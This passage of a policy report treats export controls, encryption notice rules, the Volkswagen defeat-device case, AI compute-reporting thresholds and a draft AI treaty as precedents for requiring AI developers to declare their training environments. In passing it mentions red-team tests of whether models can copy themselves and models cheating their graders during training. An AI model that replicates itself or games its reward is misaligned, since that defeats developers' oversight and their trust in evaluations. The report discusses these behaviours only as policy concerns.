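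Exporters also lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's permission. Like the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, this condition separates lawful from unlawful uses of the same item, such as software that both penetration testers and criminals may use to break into systems.

The bureau expected the rule to lead to about 170 extra licence applications a year. At 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour, it put the cost of the paperwork at

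170 × 29.6 ÷ 60 × $30 ≈ $2,520

This covers only the time spent filling in the application, not the time companies spend working out whether a product is on the list, which is much of the difficulty. The estimate of 170 is also rough, because the bureau had no export data for the new entries. Still, it suggests that a broad entry can become tolerable if the exceptions are generous enough.

### Whether surveillance exports fell

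Licensing has given governments a way to act against sellers. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers over the unlicensed sale of spyware to Turkey. But Hinck wrote in 2018 that revelations of European sales to Middle Eastern dictators had continued.

Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it copies the Arrangement's control list into its own law. It licensed NSO Group to export the phone spyware Pegasus, which some customers used against journalists and opposition politicians. The Israeli government already had the power to refuse those sales, so it did not need a better definition of intrusion software to stop them.

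These cases do not show whether total trade shrank. Sellers and buyers keep their contracts secret, and a company that expects to be refused a licence can set up in a more lenient country. Defenders can fairly say that licensing at least makes a government responsible for the exports it approves.

### Updating the list by consensus

Members revise the list every year. They submit proposals early in the year, technical experts discuss them, and members decide at a plenary meeting in Vienna in December. Some changes narrow the list as technology spreads. Before 2012, for example, it covered every machine tool that could cut along five axes, and members then limited the entry to the most precise ones. In December 2025 they removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they considered to have no military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement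 Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

Members then have to update their national laws, and the start date varies by member, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. The EU's November 2025 update incorporated the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). A proposal made in March 2024 would thus have taken about 20 months to reach European law, whereas AI developers revise their training environments within weeks.

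Every addition also needs the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been able to veto controls that other members want partly because of the war. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that Russia blocked several additions. Members still agreed in December 2025 on changes to the entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes.

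At a January 2024 meeting, American and European officials discussed whether to exclude Russia or continue without it. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, called the idea "Wassenaar minus one". Russia was still a member at the end of 2025, and a growning number of states have instead adopted the blocked controls in their own law. In September 2024 the United States listed quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls.

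The EU took a similar approach when it updated its export controls in September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the update combined 2025 decisions by the Wassenaar Arrangement and two other regimes with "additional commitments" that EU states had accepted within the Arrangement. It added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council.

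Governments can avoid the veto by acting in smaller groups, but exporters then face several lists instead of one, and a customer refused in one country can try another that has not adopted the control. This matters less for the most advanced chipmaking equipment, because nearly all of it comes from a few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, whose governments can therefore control most of the supply. They would have much less control over training environments, which programmers almost anywhere can write.

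## Encryption code and engine software: two rules that made companies declare software

The Wassenaar controls require a licence to export certain software. The United States has also tried two rules that come closer to a declaration. Under one, exporters and programmers tell the government about encryption software. Under the other, carmakers must list every function, in software or hardware, that can weaken a vehicle's emission controls.

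### Licences for encryption code

Encryption can stop intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages, and for decades the United States controlled its export as a munition. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Exporters still needed a licence for every destination except Canada. Posting code on a website that foreigners could open counted as an export, but printing the same code in a book did not.

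Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought the rules were absurd and wrote a program to show why. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) recounts that he had noticed that the government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. His program, Snuffle, turned a hash function into an encryption system. Its source code (the text that programmers write and read) filled fewer than four printed pages. The code could not encrypt anything by itself because it left out the hash function, but the State Department still told him that he needed a licence to publish it, his academic paper about it and his instructions in English.

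A list of training environments could run into the same difficulty. A developer could combine an unlisted grader and unlisted tools into a listed environment in an afternoon.

### What the courts decided

Bernstein sued in February 1995, and a federal district court in California ruled for him under both the old regulations and the new ones. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed 2–1. Fletcher held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protects it as speech. The licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

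The panel objected mainly to how much power the system gave officials. They could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it. The dissenting judge accepted that source code can be expressive but thought people did not use it that way often enough to justify a challenge to the whole system.

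The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*). Before the rehearing, the government added a large exception to the regulations, and the case went back to the district court (timeline on Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to). Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government kept changing the rules to derail the case, according to a news report reposted by Information Security News. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules. The judge then dismissed the case without deciding whether those rules were constitutional, and said that Bernstein could return if the government ever threatened him (Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*).

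The other case produced a ruling that stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were on the control list, and a district court held that such code was not protected speech. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, reversed the decision. Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it in a "direct and material way". Martin left the regulations in place and sent the case back so that the district court could consider them in their amended form.

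### What the cases mean for a duty to declare code

Both cases concerned permission to publish, which a declaration does not require. An official who receives a notice can't use it to block publication, so most of the Ninth Circuit panel's objections would not apply. A rule that made developers wait for approval before releasing an environment would be much easier to challenge in an American court, especially if it set no deadline and allowed no appeal.

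The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, so a duty to declare might still be challenged on that ground. Neither court ruled on this. American courts often let regulators require factual reports from businesses, so a duty to name an environment and describe its purpose would probably survive. A duty to publish the whole environment would be more likely to be struck down, because prompts are usually in plain English, and Fletcher considered Bernstein's English instructions closer to the core of protected speech than his source code.

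Martin's test also affects the design of a declaration regime, because the government would struggle to show that unchecked declarations directly reduced any harm.

### From permission to notification

The exception of January 2000 applied to published source code. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000), then the Commerce Department's export control office, wrote it partly to accommodate open-source development. Programmers no longer needed a licence to post encryption code, but they had to send the government an e-mail with the web address, or a copy of the code, by the time they posted it.

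Commercial products followed in stages. In 2002 the office, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), let companies export stronger mass-market encryption to most countries without a licence after a 30-day review. Officials authorised these products one at a time until the bureau's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) removed the 30-day wait for less sensitive ones. A company then registered once, classified its own products and reported them after the end of the year. The bureau later abolished the registration but kept the 30-day review for more sensitive items, such as code-breaking tools and the equipment that runs large networks.

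The yearly self-classification report is a spreadsheet, due by 1 February, with one row for each product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page, *Annual self-classification*, lists the spreadsheet's 12 columns. They include the product's name, model number, maker, type and place on the control list, along with the company's contact details and whether any of its products contain foreign encryption components. Six of the columns describe the company and are the same in every row. No column covers how the encryption works, though the bureau can demand technical details later.

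Companies report each product only once, so the spreadsheet lists launches and does not track later changes. Even for the sensitive products that officials review, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not require a new review for patches, upgrades or changes of name. A company needs one if it changes the encryption method or another technical feature that affects the product's eligibility. The bureau therefore avoids many filings about ordinary updates, but it has to trust companies to recognise which updates need a new review.

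The e-mail rule for published code handles frequent changes differently. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, someone who sends officials a copy of the code must send another whenever the encryption functions change. Someone who sends a web address must write again only if the address changes, because officials can look up the current version. Declaring a location could also suit training environments, which developers revise constantly. Most of them are private, though, so the developer would have to give the authority access to its code repository, a much larger concession than sending an e-mail.

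### What the notices taught and what they cost

In March 2021 the bureau dropped most of these notices. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) ended the e-mails for published source code and for test versions of software unless they use "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and that nobody has otherwise published. It also ended the yearly report for most mass-market products. The bureau expected 80% fewer e-mails about source code. For the yearly reports, it estimated that 75% covered only mass-market products and that 80% of those products used standard methods, so the reduction would be

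0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, or 60%

The bureau said the change would reduce the burden on exporters while still meeting national security aims. It gave no example of what officials had learned from the notices. They may have learned things they do not publish, since copies go to an office at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters. At the least, the notices gave the government a record of who was making encryption and where programmers were posting it. The government's lawyer in Bernstein's case had told the court that officials did not want researchers "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm". The 2021 rule suggests that they had little interest in notices about standard encryption either. A notice adds little if the program uses a standard method that anyone can look up, which is probably why the bureau kept the requirement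 only for non-standard encryption.

The paperwork took little time. The bureau puts the average filing under its licence exceptions at 1.5 hours, but that figure covers all 18 exceptions and excludes the time engineers and lawyers spend working out a product's classification. The rules also burdened speech, because programmers had to tell the government what they were publishing. *Spring Cleaning* (2021), by the law firm Goodwin, called the end of most e-mailed notices "a subtle but important win for free speech". The yearly report is still required for other products, and its format appears in a copy of the rules that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026.

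### Listing what engine software does

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, it needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets emission standards. The application must list every "auxiliary emission control device". In EPA's *Definitions* (2014), the term covers "any element of design" that senses conditions such as temperature, speed or gear to adjust the emission controls, so a few lines of software can qualify as well as hardware.

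EPA's *Information requirements* (2011) sets out what the manufacturer must say about each one:

- what it senses and what it controls
- why the vehicle needs it
- if it makes the emission controls less effective, a detailed justification
- why it is not a "defeat device", which the law bans

Many of these functions are legitimate. For example, engines often send some exhaust back into the cylinders to reduce nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that contribute to smog. In very cold weather, moisture in that exhaust can damage parts, so the software may reduce the flow below a certain temperature. The manufacturer has to declare and explain this. A function that weakens the controls in ordinary driving is generally a defeat device unless the official test substantially covers the same conditions or the vehicle needs the function for starting or to prevent damage or an accident. Like the Chemical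 Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, this definition depends partly on purpose, but the manufacturer has to state that purpose in writing before it sells any cars.

The rule also requires the manufacturer to notify EPA of each change during production by the time it introduces the change. The manufacturer must describe the change, give the reason for it, identify the vehicles affected and state the effect on emissions. EPA can demand detailed technical descriptions and settings, which the manufacturer must supply within 15 business days. Carmakers declare functions, which are far fewer than lines of code, and do not have to hand over all their source code at the outset. An engineer can learn much more from this declaration than from a row in the encryption spreadsheet.

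### Measuring Volkswagen's cars on the road

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with an undeclared software function that recognised official tests and turned on the full emission controls only during them. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the 2-litre vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving, and the 3-litre vehicles up to nine times.

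Official checks missed Volkswagen's defeat devices for years. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci 2015), a briefing for Congress, describes two of these checks: manufacturers had to test some vehicles after sale, and EPA tested a few dozen a year at its own laboratory in Michigan. Neither found a problem, because both relied on standard test procedures. Reading Volkswagen's applications would not have revealed the devices either, because the applications did not mention them.

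Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had hired them because some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more in real use. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). A BMW diesel in the same study met its targets, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the limits of diesel technology.

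The measurements did not show what was causing the pollution. Volkswagen first blamed a software fault and offered a voluntary recall. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The regulators had leverage because Volkswagen needed their approval to sell its next diesel models. The full extent took longer to emerge. EPA's first notice about the 3-litre engines, in November 2015, covered only model years 2014 to 2016. Less than three weeks later, Volkswagen officials told the agency that the function had been in all its American 3-litre diesels since 2009.

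The duty to declare did not prevent the fraud, but it made the fraud easier to punish. In its notice of violation, EPA accused Volkswagen of leaving the function out of its applications as well as breaking the ban on defeat devices. A company that has left a function off a mandatory list will struggle to argue later that the function was an innocent way to protect the engine.

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. It also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, including customs claims. Spread over the American vehicles, these two payments come to

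($2.8 billion + $1.5 billion) ÷ 590,000 ≈ $7,300 each

A separate settlement in 2016, worth up to $14.7 billion, paid for buying back or repairing 2-litre cars and for reducing pollution elsewhere.

Volkswagen knew that others had been caught. Yacobucci lists cases going back to 1973, including one against Volkswagen, and a 1998 settlement in which Honda paid $267 million. Heavy penalties may not deter a company that expects to pass every test. EPA seems to have recognised this, because a week after its first notice it told manufacturers it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks.

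### Europe's rules of 2016

Volkswagen reportedly installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide. European governments also failed to discover the function. They relied more than EPA did on testing models before sale, and had no routine programme for checking cars on the road. European law had banned defeat devices for years, but it did not require carmakers to describe their emission software in nearly as much detail as American rules did.

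The European Commission closed much of that gap in April 2016 with Regulation 2016/646. Manufacturers seeking approval for a new model now had to give the authority an "extended documentation package". In it, they had to explain how the emission controls normally work, describe every auxiliary strategy that changes them and the conditions in which it operates, and identify which strategies were likely to be active during official tests. The last requirement is particularly useful because it makes the manufacturer state in advance where a car might behave differently in the test than on the road.

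The package is strictly confidential. The authority can either keep it or review and date it, then leave it with the manufacturer, which must produce it for inspection on request. Dating it fixes the version, so the manufacturer can't quietly rewrite its explanation after an investigation begins. A similar arrangement might reassure AI developers who fear that a regulator would leak their training methods.

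The Commission also brought in road tests. From September 2017, new diesel car models had to stay within 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides when testers drove them on ordinary roads with portable equipment:

80 × 2.1 = 168 milligrams per kilometre

The allowance was generous, and critics thought it too lenient. But a car emitting 20 times the laboratory limit would have failed by a wide margin, regardless of what its manufacturer had documented.

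### Collecting notices and testing products

The difference in enforcement partly reflects what each government wanted. By 2000 the United States had largely given up trying to stop the spread of ordinary encryption, so the notices were left over from a licensing system, and a mistake in one did little harm. Officials at Fort Meade review the yearly reports, but the rules do not provide for routinely testing the products listed in them. A company could therefore report a secret encryption method as a standard one, and its entry would look no different from the others.

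Regulators of car emissions had a legal limit and an instrument that measures pollution. The researchers in West Virginia could find the excess without seeing Volkswagen's code, and they didn't need the company's permission to test cars already on sale. The list of functions became useful once they had a suspicious measurement, because Volkswagen then had to explain a difference that its declaration did not account for. Tests of finished models could similarly show behavior that a declaration of training environments doesn't explain, although there is no agreed unit for measuring autonomy and a developer may never put its most capable model on sale.

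## Reporting thresholds and export controls already tried on AI

Governments have mostly used the total FLOP used to train a model to decide which AI developers must report to them, because computation is much easier to measure than autonomy.

| Rule | Threshold | What developers report | Recipient | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Training plans, security, test results | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
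| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice within two weeks, then risk assessments and serious incidents | European Commission | In effect since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety documents and critical incidents | The public and the state's emergency office | In effect since January 2026 |

### The American order of 2023

Executive order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any "ongoing or planned activities related to training" a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. The red-team results included those from any tests of whether the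 model could copy itself.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too, with their location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for models in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

The government could therefore have compared reported clusters with reported models, much as the IAEA compares centrifuge rotors with centrifuges. A reported cluster that had run for months without a reported model would have needed explaining. But a cluster a tenth as fast was exempt, even though it could have reached 10²⁶ operations in about four months at full speed.

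Biden's officials meant these numbers to be provisional, and the order told the Commerce Department to replace and regularly update them. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His order 14409, of June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models" but relies on voluntary oversight and requires no licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

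### The European and Californian thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which broadly means it could harm public safety, health or rights on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notice that its model does not pose such a risk. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

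A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains why developers can give notice before training ends: they have to allocate computing resources in advance. For example, a developer might book 8,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and expect each chip to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

8,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵

A developer knows when it books the compute for a training run that it will cross the European threshold. It could not forecast its list of environments nearly as well, because developers such as Reflection change their tasks and graders mid-run.

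The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, as the accounting firm EY (2025) notes. Its criteria include the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Act's annex adds the model's level of autonomy. Of the three rules, this comes closest to the distinction in a tool-only rule, although here autonomy only leads to more supervision. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act as adopted let the Commission impose fines from 2 August 2026.

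California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, returned to the earlier threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer that releases a model above this threshold must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

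Large developers must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This matters for agents because a company could use a very capable one for its own research and never sell it.

### No field for environments

None of the three rules requires developers to list their training environments. Biden's order did not mention environments, though it was broad enough for officials to have asked about them. SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning only to make developers include it in a model's total training compute.

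The EU requires the most detail about training. In July 2025 the Commission published a Model Documentation Form, which developers can fill in and keep ready for its officials. The form has fields for the stages and methods of training, what the model is meant to optimise, where the data came from and how much computation the developer used. It has no separate field for reinforcement-learning environments, so a developer could truthfully write "reinforcement learning on coding and office tasks" and leave officials with little idea of which specific tasks the model was trained on.

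Compute totals also don't show what kind of training a developer did. Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for text prediction and 2 × 10²⁵ for agentic training, while another uses 11 × 10²⁵ for text prediction alone. Both report 1.1 × 10²⁶, so a regulator enforcing a tool-only rule couldn't tell from the totals which developer had done agentic training.

### Software that trains a network to read satellite images

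The United States has also tried to list AI software itself. A 2018 law required the Commerce Department to control exports of "emerging" technologies. In January 2020 it issued its first such rule for AI software, according to the law firm White & Case's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First "Emerging Technology" Control*. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

The entry is the nearest thing to a listed training environment that any government is known to have adopted, because it described a program for training a model instead of the finished model. The text in the Federal Register's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered software "specially designed" for training a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network", a type of network widely used to recognise images. The software had to do all of these things:

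- let a user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore
- adjust the scale, colour and rotation of the examples to look for
- train the network on the examples
- use the trained network to find the same kind of object in other images

The description would have covered a program that let an analyst draw boxes around tanks in satellite photographs and then learned to find more tanks. The seller could have avoided the control by removing the graphical interface and letting customers load files of marked images. The description also would not have covered a program built on a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and researchers were using transformers to recognise images before the end of 2020.

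Unlike the intrusion software entries, the imagery entry was so specific that it probably affected few companies, but anyone could avoid it with modest changes. The generic entries in the chemical schedules are both broad and precise because chemists can state exactly which parts of a molecule may vary, whereas software has no equivalent of a phosphorus core that every variant must share.

The department could act quickly because it used a temporary category, which let the control take effect on the day of publication, before the public commented. A temporary entry lasts one year, and officials can extend it twice if they have proposed the same control to a multilateral regime, in this case the Wassenaar Arrangement. Because of the pandemic, the Arrangement did not formally convene in 2020 and had too little time for the proposal in 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's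 *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The second extension ran to 6 January 2023, and a third would have required a senior official to find that it served national security or foreign policy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's table of temporary controls lists that date as when the software would move into the residual category of goods that seldom need a licence, so the control appears to have lapsed.

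### Model weights

In January 2025, in the last week of Biden's term, the Commerce Department added the weights of finished AI models to its list of export-controlled items. This would have imposed the first export controls on model weights anywhere, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The listing was part of a larger package on AI chips, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

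The Bureau of Industry and Security summarized the control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". "Closed-weight" means that the developer has not published the weights. The threshold was again 10²⁶ operations. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the control would have loosened automatically as open models improved. Wassenaar's public-domain exemption rests on similar reasoning.

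Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement had only stopped enforcement and that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule 18 months after the announcement, on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rescission removed the entry for weights. Since officials never enforced the control on weights, it provides no evidence about whether a licence requirement can keep weights in a country.

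The November rule concentrates on access to chips instead. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a "total processing performance" of 12 million. That unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For the 16-bit operations common in AI training, the threshold works out at

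12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second

This is less than a hundredth of the cluster size in Biden's order. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between buildings.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops use to suggest products, because the bureau considers them less of a threat. American export law already separates one narrow use of AI from general-purpose training on the same chips. To rely on the exemption, a data centre must know what its customers are running. Under a tool-only rule, it would need to know this for far more kinds of software.

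### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

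Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, replied in the same discussion that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed the threshold. If they do, the company still has duties under SB 53, but it does not have to publish the law's report for each smaller model. The EU's lower threshold probably covers many of the models that fall below California's.

The disclosure also showed how hard it is to check such a figure from outside. Nesov had estimated that one generation of Claude models used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks several of them were below 10²⁶. An authority with only public information could have made the same mistake. Developers usually keep these totals secret for commercial reasons, so regulators depend on what companies declare unless they can inspect computing records.

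Anthropic wants a lower threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has proposed 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, escaped regulation because the rules relied only on the higher threshold. A company lobbying on its own regulation deserves some suspicion, but McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

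### How fast a fixed threshold ages

A fixed threshold gradually covers less because developers find ways to get the same capability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training computation, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more computation, and b measures the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, because models in the same family share the same methods. This gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

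e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ operations needs only 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after t years. The time for a tenfold fall is

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

The estimate of six is uncertain. Results for the three families ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. An earlier estimate, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), was about three. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the most efficient training methods, they got about nine. The table applies the rates of three, six and nine to the threshold in Biden's order.

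| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed in December 2026 to match 10²⁶ in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 15 months | 4 × 10²³ |
| 9 times | 13 months | 1 × 10²³ |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could now match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 without reaching the EU's threshold. The calculation assumes that methods improve equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. They also left out distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs. These can be capable after a small training run because another developer has already done much of the computation.

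Anthropic's proposed cut to 10²⁵ would offset about 15 months of progress at the middle rate, and SB 53 was 14 months old when Kaplan published his figures. Legislators would have to make a similar cut every year or so to keep covering the same capability. Each cut would bring in more developers, because chips are also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly improvement in methods, that cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of nearly eight each year. A training run that cost $100 million would cost about $13 million a year later and $1.6 million the year after that.

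Whether a threshold should fall depends on its purpose. Leading developers tend to use more computation over time, so a regulator interested only in the few most advanced models might have to raise it. The Commission says it may adjust the European threshold so that it continues "to single out the most advanced models", which could mean raising or lowering it. A tool-only rule applies to what a system can do, regardless of how many others can do the same, so its threshold would have to fall.

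Computation is still useful for finding developers who might need closer attention. Nesov notes that the most dangerous capabilities may still require large training runs. He roughly guesses that a developer using the newest methods would need about 10²⁶ operations to match one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026. A threshold near that figure would catch such a developer this year, though perhaps not in 2028.

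Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. The loss reflects better methods as well as more computation, so a limit based on it would not become outdated the way a FLOP threshold does. But Kaplan stresses that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could train a model in agentic environments for months after the loss was measured without changing the figure.

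## A draft treaty that would make developers declare training code and data

Existing laws make some developers report how much computation they used, but not what they trained their models to do. A draft international agreement from November 2025 would require developers to let inspectors see all of their training code and data before starting even a fairly small training run. In practice, this would include their training environments.

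### The draft and its authors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of 15 articles, with notes on each. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they fear that developers are close to building one that nobody can control. The treaty would postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which the authors think could take decades.

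According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the team wrote an earlier version because members of Congress and others had asked which laws would help. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already offered a text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the first two members of an Executive Council. The Council would oversee a Coalition Technical Body, which would employ experts and coordinate inspections. Member states would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored buildings and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. As a last resort, they could use force against anyone building superintelligence.

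The draft treaty would limit the training of general models whether or not they act autonomously, so it is not a tool-only rule. But it would protect much the same activities as a tool-only rule. The technical body could authorise larger training runs for self-driving vehicles or medical technology, and research on specific applications would remain unrestricted.

### What developers would have to report

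Article IV sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, inspectors' approval, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The limit in the last row matters most for agentic training, which developers usually apply to an existing model. An authority could not stop people from using the many existing models that are free to download, but it might stop large-scale further training. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for agentic training would reach 200 times this limit.

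Suppose a company plans a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP on a new model. Under the draft treaty, its government must first send the technical body a report with all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. The body's staff can read the material at the training site, under supervision and with a log of what they open. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

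The draft does not name training environments, but it counts reinforcement learning as training. An environment consists of code and data, so a developer would have little excuse for leaving it out of a declaration. Environments are also the part of reinforcement learning that a developer can show in advance, because the model learns mostly from its own rollouts, which don't exist until the run begins.

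The amount of material would be a problem. Reflection kept nearly a million tasks for Beam. An inspector who read one a minute for eight hours a day would need

1,000,000 ÷ 480 ≈ 2,083 working days

or about eight years. The technical body would also approve a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance, and the developer would report each one when making it. That might cover a new mix of tasks. It would not obviously cover a grader that engineers rewrite because the model has found a way of cheating that nobody foresaw.

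Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body could use the data to check that developers are not training models for especially dangerous tasks, such as automating AI research. This use is very close to the purpose of declaring environments.

### Sixteen chips for a week

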